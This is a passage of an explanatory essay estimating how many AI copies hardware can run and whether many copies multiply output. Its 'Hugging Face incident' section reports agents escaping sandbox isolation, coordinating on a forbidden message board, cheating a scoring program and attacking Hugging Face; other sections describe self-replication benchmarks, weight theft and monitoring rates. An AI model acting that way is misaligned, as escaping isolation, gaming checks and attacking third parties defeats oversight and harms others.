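How much more many copies can get done depends on the kind of work. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a program runs on many processors. If n processors can share a fraction f of the work and the rest has to happen in sequence, the program runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast. By this formula, if copies of a mind can share 90% of a project, a thousand of them will finish it 9.9 times as fast as one would, and no number of copies will make it ten times as fast. Sotala also cites a reply by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who pointed out that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems instead of solving the same one faster. A thousand artificial lawyers could likewise work on separate contracts without waiting for each other, but a thousand artificial scientists working on one discovery might spend much of their time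 waiting for the same experiment to finish.

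## How AI systems are copied in practice

The first of the four premises, that a copy needs no training of its own, is the easiest to test because companies copy trained models every day. A new copy of a current model has everything the model learned in training, but lacks what a running copy has worked out since. This is the biggest difference between today's systems and the minds that Bostrom and Hanson imagined.

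### Moving a trillion weights

Copying a model means copying the file that contains its weights. Some large models have about a trillion of them. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at that size. If each weight takes up one byte, the file is 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. A 10-gigabit network line carries 1.25 × 10⁹ bytes per second:

10¹² bytes ÷ (1.25 × 10⁹ bytes per second) = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

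A home connection running at 100 megabits per second would need 22 hours.

Each new copy can then serve as a source for others. If every machine that has the file sends it to one more machine at the same speed, the number of copies doubles every 13 minutes. There would be about a thousand after two and a quarter hours and a million after four and a half. In practice the machines would run out long before that, because a model this size needs several AI chips just to hold its weights in fast memory.

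A copy has the same abilities as the original, but two copies may answer the same question differently because the program that runs them usually picks words partly at random. Companies sometimes store the weights less precisely to save memory, which may make the compressed model perform slightly worse.

### One set of weights, many conversations

A model's weights stay fixed during inference, so many conversations can share one copy. A company with a million customers online therefore does not need a million copies.

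A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip fetches weights from memory and does arithmetic with them, and the fetching is often slower. To save time, the chip can use each weight it fetches to compute the next token in many conversations, which engineers call *batching*. Only the text and some stored intermediate results are specific to each conversation. Storing these results saves the chip from processing the whole text again for every token.

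Suppose the stored results take up one gigabyte per conversation. A hundred conversations that share a one-terabyte model then need 1.1 terabytes of memory, while a hundred separate copies would need more than 100. A count of copies can therefore mean either copies of the weights or *instances*, the individual running processes that use them. Today's instances share hardware, whereas Bostrom and Hanson pictured each copied mind having its own. The chips still have to do the arithmetic for each instance, which is part of the cost of running it.

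### What an instance learns on the job

The transfer of skills that Bostrom described in 1998 works for whatever a model learned in training. But if an instance spends a day learning the oddities of one company's accounts, that knowledge exists only in the text of the session. The model's weights don't change, so other instances don't gain the knowledge.

The instance can pass the knowledge on by writing notes, which a program then adds to the text that other instances start from. Notes are even easier to copy than weights, and a thousand instances can read the same ones. But each instance has to process the notes every time it starts, they take up part of the limited amount of text a model can handle at once, and they contain only what the first instance could put into words.

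The other way is retraining. A developer collects records of successful work, trains the model on them and releases a new version. Every instance of that version has the skill. This is close to what Bostrom described, except that the developer has to decide to do it and pay for it.

*Continual learning* is the problem of building models that keep learning as they work. The main difficulty is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, because the same weights store both. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training, or by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones.

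Copying makes it harder for a model to keep learning after release. If a thousand instances each updated their own weights, they would become a thousand slightly different models. They could no longer share all their weights in memory, and combining what they had learned would be a research problem, since averaging the weights of networks that have changed in different ways can produce a network that performs badly. If they all updated one shared set of weights instead, one customer's confidential accounts might appear in answers to another customer. Developers therefore have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed between releases, even if the problem of forgetting were solved.

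Current models' achievements are "additive" in Bostrom's sense only from one release to the next. Between releases, instances have to write down what they learn to share it, as people do, but they can write and read much faster.

### How many instances are running

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the company's developer conference in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use its chatbot, ChatGPT, every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Earlier that year, OpenAI had put the figure at more than 900 million.

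Far fewer instances run at any one moment. If the average user spent half an hour a week with ChatGPT, which is only a guess, about 3.6 million people would be using it at once. The model would be idle for much of that time while they read or typed.

OpenAI's other figure comes closer to measuring work. When ChatGPT had 900 million users, OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute. Writing that much would take five million instances, each producing 50 tokens per second, or 3,000 a minute. But the total presumably includes text the models read, which they process much faster than they write, so the true number of instances was probably well below five million.

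Most of these instances answer a question and stop. *Agents* are closer to the artificial workers in Hanson's models. An agent is a model that a program runs repeatedly, with access to tools such as a web browser or code editor, until it finishes a longer task. More than 35 million people a week use OpenAI's two main agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to the Sina news report *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

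Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This count doesn't measure how much the agents got done.

Anthropic also has software that screens every action before an agent carries it out. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that the software screened more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. If all the decisions came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour, day and night. People could not check work at that rate, and most of it gets no human review. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for more automated review, and people look at about 50. The reported figures all come from Anthropic.

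### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability found a message board they were not supposed to use and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. OpenAI had run each agent in a separate *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to isolate it from the others. Some 700 of the agents eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download.

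The figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Two of its staff carried out the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, had built the biological anchors model.

Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents took less than four hours to develop a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it.

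None of this required retraining. Once the agents had a shared place to write, each could use what the others found, so notes alone can spread a discovery through a large group very quickly. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually. That seems likely, but the incident doesn't show how much the number of agents contributed, because nobody ran the same agents without the message board for comparison. Sotala hoped that copies would all work towards the same end, but some 500 agents used the board without taking part in the attack, so a shared channel and similar training are not enough to ensure this.

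### Who can make a copy

Most of the strongest models have *closed weights*, meaning that the developer keeps the model file on computers it controls and sells access. Customers can run as many instances as they are willing to pay for, but they cannot copy the model, and they lose access if the developer withdraws it.

Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run these *open-weight* models. Publication is practically irreversible because the developer can't delete other people's copies. Some companies do both. Alibaba has published a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights but sells Qwen3-Max, about four times as large, only as a service.

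Open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. In April 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

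Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such measurements. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a programmer who publishes as yaroslavvb made another using a different index, compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis.

| Published | What was compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Epoch AI) | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 (Epoch AI) | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
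| June 2026 (yaroslavvb) | General capability, GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Hacking and other cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The longer lags in the last two rows come from narrower tests, so they don't show that open models are falling further behind overall. They may mean that open models do relatively well on the popular benchmarks in a general index, perhaps because their developers target those benchmarks.

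The general lag may also be longer than four months. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points and compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The scores are imprecise, and Epoch's ranges for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 (155 to 166) overlap.

Even a one-year lag would weaken Fuller's objection about ordinary people's access. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models of at most a year earlier. If that continues, people could own human-level AI soon after the first company builds it. But this depends on developers continuing to publish their models' weights, and a company with a human-level system would have strong commercial reasons not to.

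Someone without access to a model's weights can still imitate it by collecting its answers and training another model on them. In 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to train a small model this way, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Imitation transfers only what appears in the answers, so the copy is rough, but the imitator avoids much of the cost of working out what good answers look like.

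Imitation may be one reason open models catch up with less training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about a tenth of the training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, six months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.7, and even tenfold yearly progress would cut it by a factor of only about 3. Imitation could account for some of the remaining gap, as could an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch labels speculative.

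Unlike imitation, theft gives an exact copy of a model. The Stanford researchers had trained a small model, Meta's LLaMA. Meta offered it only to approved researchers, but somebody posted its weights online about a week after the release. Hanson's warning about stolen uploads applies equally to weights. The size of the file gives the owner some protection, because a strict limit on outgoing traffic can stretch a 13-minute transfer into days and make it easier to notice.

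### Systems that copy themselves

In all these cases a person decides to make the copy. A system that copied itself would have to do the same work without help and probably against its owner's wishes.

*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, starting up on new computers, and staying there for a long time. None of the five models tested posed a credible threat of replicating itself. They succeeded at many of the steps but struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running reliably.

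In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI found that success rates on such tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It described the tests as simplified and thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

A system's success rate on single steps can overstate its chance of completing all of them. A system with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only 13% of the time. But if it could keep trying without being caught, it would have about an even chance of succeeding within five attempts. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether anyone notices the failures. The AISI figures predate the 2026 models and probably understate how well those models would do on the same tests.

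The agents in the Hugging Face incident got around the barriers meant to isolate them, which is a skill related to self-copying. But OpenAI had started these agents itself, and they worked together without making new copies of the model.

A self-copying system would also need somewhere to run. Sotala's calculation for stolen personal computers counted only their processing speed. A terabyte of weights would fill the memory of more than 60 computers with 16 gigabytes each, and the computers would have to exchange data over home internet connections for every token. A model that size would run very slowly there, if at all, so it would need to take over machines in a data centre, which have fewer owners who are more likely to be monitoring them. Smaller models would be easier to run on stolen personal computers, but they are less capable.

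## How many copies the available hardware can run

Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training has enough chips to run many copies. Published estimates range from about a million to several hundred million copies, where a copy means a running instance.

### From a training budget to a number of copies

When a model processes one token, it multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token.) That is two operations per weight, so a model with N active weights uses about 2N FLOP per token. During training, backpropagation adds about 4N more, so training takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND FLOP for D tokens.

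A developer who spent the training budget on running the model instead could process this many tokens:

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The size of the model cancels out. If D is 15 trillion, the compute used for training could generate 45 trillion tokens. A copy that generates 10 tokens a second produces about 315 million a year, so that compute could run about 143,000 copies for a year. If the training took only three months, the same chips could run about 570,000 copies at once, for as long as the developer kept the chips.

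How much work the copies can do depends heavily on how many tokens each job takes. If jobs take a hundred times as many tokens as expected, the 143,000 copies will do only as much work as 1,430 would have.

The formula also leaves out several factors that reduce the number of copies. Agents read much more than they write. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, more than 85% of agents' tokens come from text they have already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. The stored results for that text take up memory, which limits how many conversations a chip can handle at once. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5% to 30% of their rated speed during inference. If a developer's chips ran at 40% of their rated speed during training and 10% during inference, the 143,000 copies would fall to about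 36,000.

This count is too low because the D in the formula includes only the text a model learned from. Developers now also train models by letting them attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever worked. The total training compute may therefore be considerably larger than the formula gives, and would run more copies.

### Rebuilding the published counts

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used this kind of reasoning in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) to estimate that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. His inputs, adapted from Cotra's report, were 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, of running time, which is enough to run 317 million copies for a year each,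 as he estimated.

Karnofsky's count is about 2,200 times the 143,000 above, mostly because his figures imply far more training. In Cotra's framework, a second of a language model's time is three or four words, or about 4.5 tokens. Karnofsky's budget would therefore produce 4.5 × 10¹⁶ tokens, and by the 3D rule his model must have trained on a third of that, or 15,000 trillion. That is a thousand times the figure in the example, while current language models train on tens of trillions of tokens. His hundreds of millions of copies require a model that takes little compute to run but an extraordinary amount to train.

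Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated the number of copies from chip supply and token prices in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected tens of millions of chips to be available by 2027, each costing about $1 an hour. At the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so 30 million chips would produce a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. This gives about 170 million human equivalents, which he rounded up to 200 million. He set aside half the chips for experiments, leaving enough for 100 million human equivalents. The estimate depends on human-level AI costing no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did, and on each of its tokens accomplishing as much as a token of human thought.

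Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of OpenAI's "digital workers" is more careful about both assumptions. It estimates OpenAI's daily output in two ways:

- OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for running models, enough for 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which is Epoch's guess for GPT-5, that makes roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens.
- ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, with a quarter more for other companies' software, that makes 20 trillion.

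Epoch put OpenAI's total at about 19 trillion tokens a day and used two methods to convert that into human workers. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's total would equal the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to finish programming tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the total equals 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods to get a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate counts only work that the models can already do.

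An estimate based on the brain's computation is much lower. If running a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as Carlsmith estimates, OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would run only about 100,000 brains. Epoch says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, projects far fewer copies running much faster. It forecasts that a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at the end of 2027, each thinking at 500 words a second. It takes this to be 50 times human speed, so the million copies would be equivalent to 50 million copies running at human speed. Together they would produce nearly 60 trillion tokens a day, three times Epoch's estimate for all of OpenAI in 2025, using 6% of the leading company's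 computing power. The scenario relies on specialised inference chips and on large gains in algorithmic efficiency during 2027.

In the newest estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many agents the whole industry's hardware could run. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, to estimate how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips could be supplied from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. The result, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models. An agent can work 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees. The same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model.

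| Count | Hardware | Copies | What each copy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | The computing that trained the model | 317 million, for a year | A human-level mind at roughly human speed |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Half of the tens of millions of chips expected in 2027 | 100 million | A thinker producing 100 tokens a minute |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) | Eight hours of human work a day, on tasks GPT-5 can do |
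| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's computing, end of 2027 | 1 million | A superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | All AI chips that memory shipments through 2027 allow | 33 to 171 million | One agent that never stops |

The counts are less similar than they look. Karnofsky and Aschenbrenner assume that each copy is as capable as a person, while Li and Bye count sessions of existing models and don't claim that each session does a person's job.

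### Ord's objection

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the first human-level system might be too expensive to run in large numbers. Much of the improvement in models since 2024 has come from letting them reason for longer rather than from larger training runs. If developers reach human level this way, every hour of the system's work will take an enormous amount of inference. The system could cost more than a human worker, and the available chips would run few copies.

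If Ord is right, some of the cost in the earlier formula, F + nc, moves from training (F) to running the system (c). A system that costs $5,000 to do an hour of work that a person does for $50 will replace almost no one, however many copies its owner could make.

Ord also describes a case in which the objection would fail. Developers can use heavy inference *during* training, by having a model reason at length and then training it to reach the same answers quickly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way, using slow search to find good moves and then training its network to pick them quickly. The extra compute then counts toward F, and the finished system needs little compute to run. Developers already do some of this, so whether the objection holds depends largely on how well the method works for long and open-ended jobs.

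The main reply to Ord is that expensive systems will become cheaper. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepts that current training methods lead models to use more inference but thinks Ord underestimates how fast costs fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a large set of benchmark prices and found that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering had fallen five- to tenfold a year. In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman, also of Epoch AI, measured a faster fall across five benchmarks, of 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

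Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the best available models had become 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, which fits Ord's account of the frontier. The two trends are compatible because developers keep spending more to reach new levels of performance while older levels get cheaper. The first human-level system could therefore be very expensive to run, and a system of the same ability could be fairly cheap a few years later.

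If a system costs a hundred times a person's wage, its cost would fall to that wage in roughly 2.9 years at a fivefold decline per year, two years at tenfold and 1.8 years at 13-fold. Ord's objection is strongest for those first few years, which could still be important because they would give a society some time to see what was coming.

### One benchmark from $4,500 to 52 cents

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% by generating a huge number of attempts at each puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, later estimated that this cost about $4,500 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle it had paid people.

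A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then reached 98% at $0.52. Scores had risen while the cost per puzzle fell almost nine-thousandfold, from 900 times the human price to a tenth of it.

This is the pattern that Ord's critics describe, but ARC-AGI-1 is a favourable example because developers had a well-known target and the puzzles are short. The starting price is also an estimate for a model that OpenAI never sold in that form. According to an older Epoch AI summary, the price of a fixed level of performance falls between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. A forecaster who picked the fastest case would expect almost no delay between an expensive first system and a cheap one.

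The price of reaching a given benchmark score may also fall faster than the price of ordinary work. A small model can match a larger one's score on a test its developers prepared it for and still do worse on an unfamiliar week-long job. The 5- to 13-fold rates all come from benchmarks, so the delays calculated from them are probably too short.

### Memory and the number of agents per chip

A chip's rated speed is a poor guide to how many agents it can run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by their memory and the connections between chips, as well as by their arithmetic performance.

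*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a more direct test of capacity, which replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives NVIDIA's reported results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A GB300 handled 57.5 agents and an H200, from the previous generation, handled 1.4, so the GB300 ran about 41 times as many copies per chip.

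Li's model gives a GB300 only an eightfold advantage. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the model assumes every agent has a context of 262,000 tokens in memory and adds about 1,000 more with each request. The model doesn't account for software quality. When Epoch AI checked it using Kimi K3, a GB300 produced about half the predicted output.

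If Li and Bye used the figure of 57.5 agents per chip to get their 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents, they expect memory shipments to supply about 33 million GB300s. Their 33 to 171 million frontier agents would then come to between one and five per chip. DeepSeek's more efficient model allows roughly ten to sixty times as many copies, but each is less capable.

Memory also limits the supply of chips. Four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so there is little left to take from other buyers. Manufacturers already give high-bandwidth memory priority over ordinary memory, which leaves less for people buying PCs. A new plant costs $15 to $20 billion and typically takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, which says shortages could last through at least 2027.

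Even so, AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew even faster, by 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. Most of the extra gain came from Nvidia's move to the generation that includes the GB300, and Epoch AI expects the next generation to improve on it only about 2.2-fold. The number of agents the world can run should therefore keep rising, but more slowly than in that year.

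### Power and the running cost

The chips also need electricity and buildings. In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and required over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If a GB300 uses about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the machine, 33 million of them would need about 66 gigawatts. Li and Bye warn that data centre construction could delay the use of this hardware. Some delay is likely, because the power supply would have to grow more than sixfold within about two years.

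Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the United States will be able to supply enough electricity, but he expects a severe shortage of memory. He thinks the tightest limit by 2030 will be ASML, the company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

The podcast's host puts the rent for a gigawatt of AI hardware at $10 to $13 billion a year. At 2 kilowatts per chip, renting one GB300 costs $20,000 to $26,000 a year. With one to five frontier agents on each chip, running one agent all year costs about $4,000 to $26,000 in hardware and power, or at most $3 an hour.

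Customers pay much more than the hardware costs. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the projected computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing that revenue among a fifth of the agents gives $9 to $92 for each hour an agent runs, depending on which ends of the revenue and agent-count ranges are paired. The difference between price and hardware cost has to cover training, idle chips and profit, though errors in these rough estimates could account for some of it.

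An hour of an agent's time costs about the same as an hour of a professional's at the high end, and less at the low end. But agents and people do different amounts of work in an hour, so the price of a finished job is a better comparison. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 for a software engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5. For jobs that models can do reliably, running a copy therefore already costs less than its work is worth.

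That is still a serious restriction. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### How many human-level copies, and how soon

Suppose a company builds human-level AI when the hardware in Li and Bye's projection is running, and controls a tenth of that hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, so a tenth is about right for one leading developer. If the new system needs no more computing than today's frontier agents, the company can run 3 to 17 million copies.

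Ord's argument suggests that it may need much more. The table shows how many copies the company could run at first, and how long it would take to reach 3 to 17 million. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year, and these algorithms also let a company run more copies on chips it already owns. If the company's hardware also grows 3.3-fold a year, the number of copies grows about tenfold a year.

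| Computing per copy, compared with today's frontier agents | Copies at first | Years to reach 3 to 17 million, same hardware | Years, growing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 to 17 million | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times | 330,000 to 1.7 million | 2.1 | 1 |
| 100 times | 33,000 to 170,000 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 1,000 times | 3,300 to 17,000 | 6.3 | 3 |

The available hardware could run fewer copies of a brain emulation than of any of these. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so, ignoring memory, the world's entire stock in January 2026 could have run about 15,000 emulations at the level of spiking neurons, or one at the level of electrical activity within neurons. Hanson's billion copies of a single lawyer are a very long way off unless emulation turns out to need much less computation than Sandberg and Bostrom estimated.

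Even the 3,300 to 17,000 copies in the last row of the table would make a large research workforce. Because they never stop, they would supply the hours of 14,000 to 71,000 full-time employees. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000, many of whom don't do research. But at a thousand times the present running cost, each copy would cost $4 million to $26 million a year. The company could afford that for its most valuable research, but hardly for routine work such as bookkeeping.

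## Whether many copies get proportionally more done

The last of the four premises is that many copies together get more done than a few. Bostrom treated the number of artificial minds separately from their speed. He argued that copying would make them numerous, and that within fourteen years faster computers would let each one think over a hundred times as fast as a person. But if AI research runs into the diminishing returns he allowed for, even many artificial researchers might add little.

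### More copies or faster ones

If a company's computing power doubles seven times, it can run 128 copies of an AI where it used to run one, or run one copy 128 times as fast. The single fast copy finishes sooner when some of the work has to be done in sequence. Suppose a project takes one person a year and consists entirely of thinking. A mind that thinks 128 times as fast finishes it in just under three days. If 128 copies can share 90% of the work and have to do the rest in sequence, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/128), or 9.3, so they need 39 days.

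Adding more copies barely helps after that. It helps much more to find ways of dividing the part of the work that still happens in sequence:

| Share of the work that copies can divide | Speedup with 1,000 copies | Speedup with 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 990 |

A fast mind faces a similar limit when it has to wait. AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for a computer to finish an experiment, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait. If waiting takes up half of the one-year project, the mind that thinks 128 times as fast still needs six months. Copies have an advantage here because they can run many experiments at once, but only if there are enough chips.

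On present hardware, running more copies costs less than running each copy faster, because batching lets a chip serve many conversations at once. However, extra speed would often be more useful.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Asking several colleagues to check important work helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Copies of one model come from the same training run, so they are likely to make the same ones.

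Statistics gives a rough measure of the loss. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), averaging the judgements of n copies is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent judges. A million copies are also worth about five.

Correlated errors matter more for checking and forecasting than for production. A thousand copies that each write a different program still produce a thousand programs, though the programs may all have the same weakness. A company can lower the correlation by mixing models from different developers or by giving the copies different starting information. Sampling their words partly at random makes their answers vary, but it won't remove errors learned in training.

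### When the work is AI research

The number of copies could matter most if they work on AI itself. Better software would let a company run more copies, or more capable ones, which could then improve the software further. Economists describe research with an equation that also fits this case:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) L^k

A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and L is the number of researchers, human or artificial. The exponent k is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's efforts. At k = 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better. If b is zero, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year, but if b is above zero, that percentage shrinks as A grows.

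Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(−b) L^k. If AI does the research and L grows in proportion to A, the rate becomes proportional to A^(k−b). Progress then speeds up if k is larger than b and slows down if k is smaller.

Suppose the software's quality first doubles in a year. If k exceeds b by 0.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the eleventh takes three months. If k is 0.2 less than b, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the eleventh takes four years. In the first case, A would reach infinity in less than eight years, which is impossible, so the equation must stop applying before then, though we can't tell from it when.

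Nobody has measured k and b for a workforce of AIs, but researchers can estimate the ratio k/b by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If efficiency and effort both doubled every year, the ratio would be 1, the threshold for acceleration. In a 2025 analysis, Tom Davidson, who had built the successor to Cotra's biological anchors model, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2. The middle value implies acceleration, but the range extends well below the threshold.

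Computing power for experiments also grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may be due to the added computing power. Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that the feedback could still be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of Epoch AI, doubted that a surge of artificial researchers would achieve much unless computing power for experiments grew as well.

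The disagreement is largely about how well thinking can replace experiments. If research effort is the square root of the product of labour and computing, a hundred times as much labour on the same chips gives ten times the effort. But if every experiment requires a fixed amount of both, extra labour achieves nothing once all the chips are busy.

### What AI help has done for productivity

Today's agents mostly assist people, so the available evidence concerns the productivity of people who use them. METR (2026) compares two experiments with open-source programmers. In the first, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when programmers used AI. In the second, AI cut the time by 18% for programmers who had taken part in the first and by 4% for new recruits, though both results are also consistent with no effect. The true gain could be much larger, because the programmers and tasks that benefit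 most may be missing from the second experiment.

People's own estimates are higher. In a survey by METR (2026), participants thought AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. Value may rise less than speed because people spend some of the time they save on work nobody needs, such as extra reports. METR expected this difference and gives reasons to suspect that even the value estimates are too high.

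Thomas Kwa of METR applies similar reasoning to code, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck and used to take half of everyone's time, faster coding can at most double the amount of code. If a company's code output has grown much more than that, either AI is also speeding up the other work or people are writing code they wouldn't have bothered to write before.

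Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development. If that 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from AI's help with work that people still lead.

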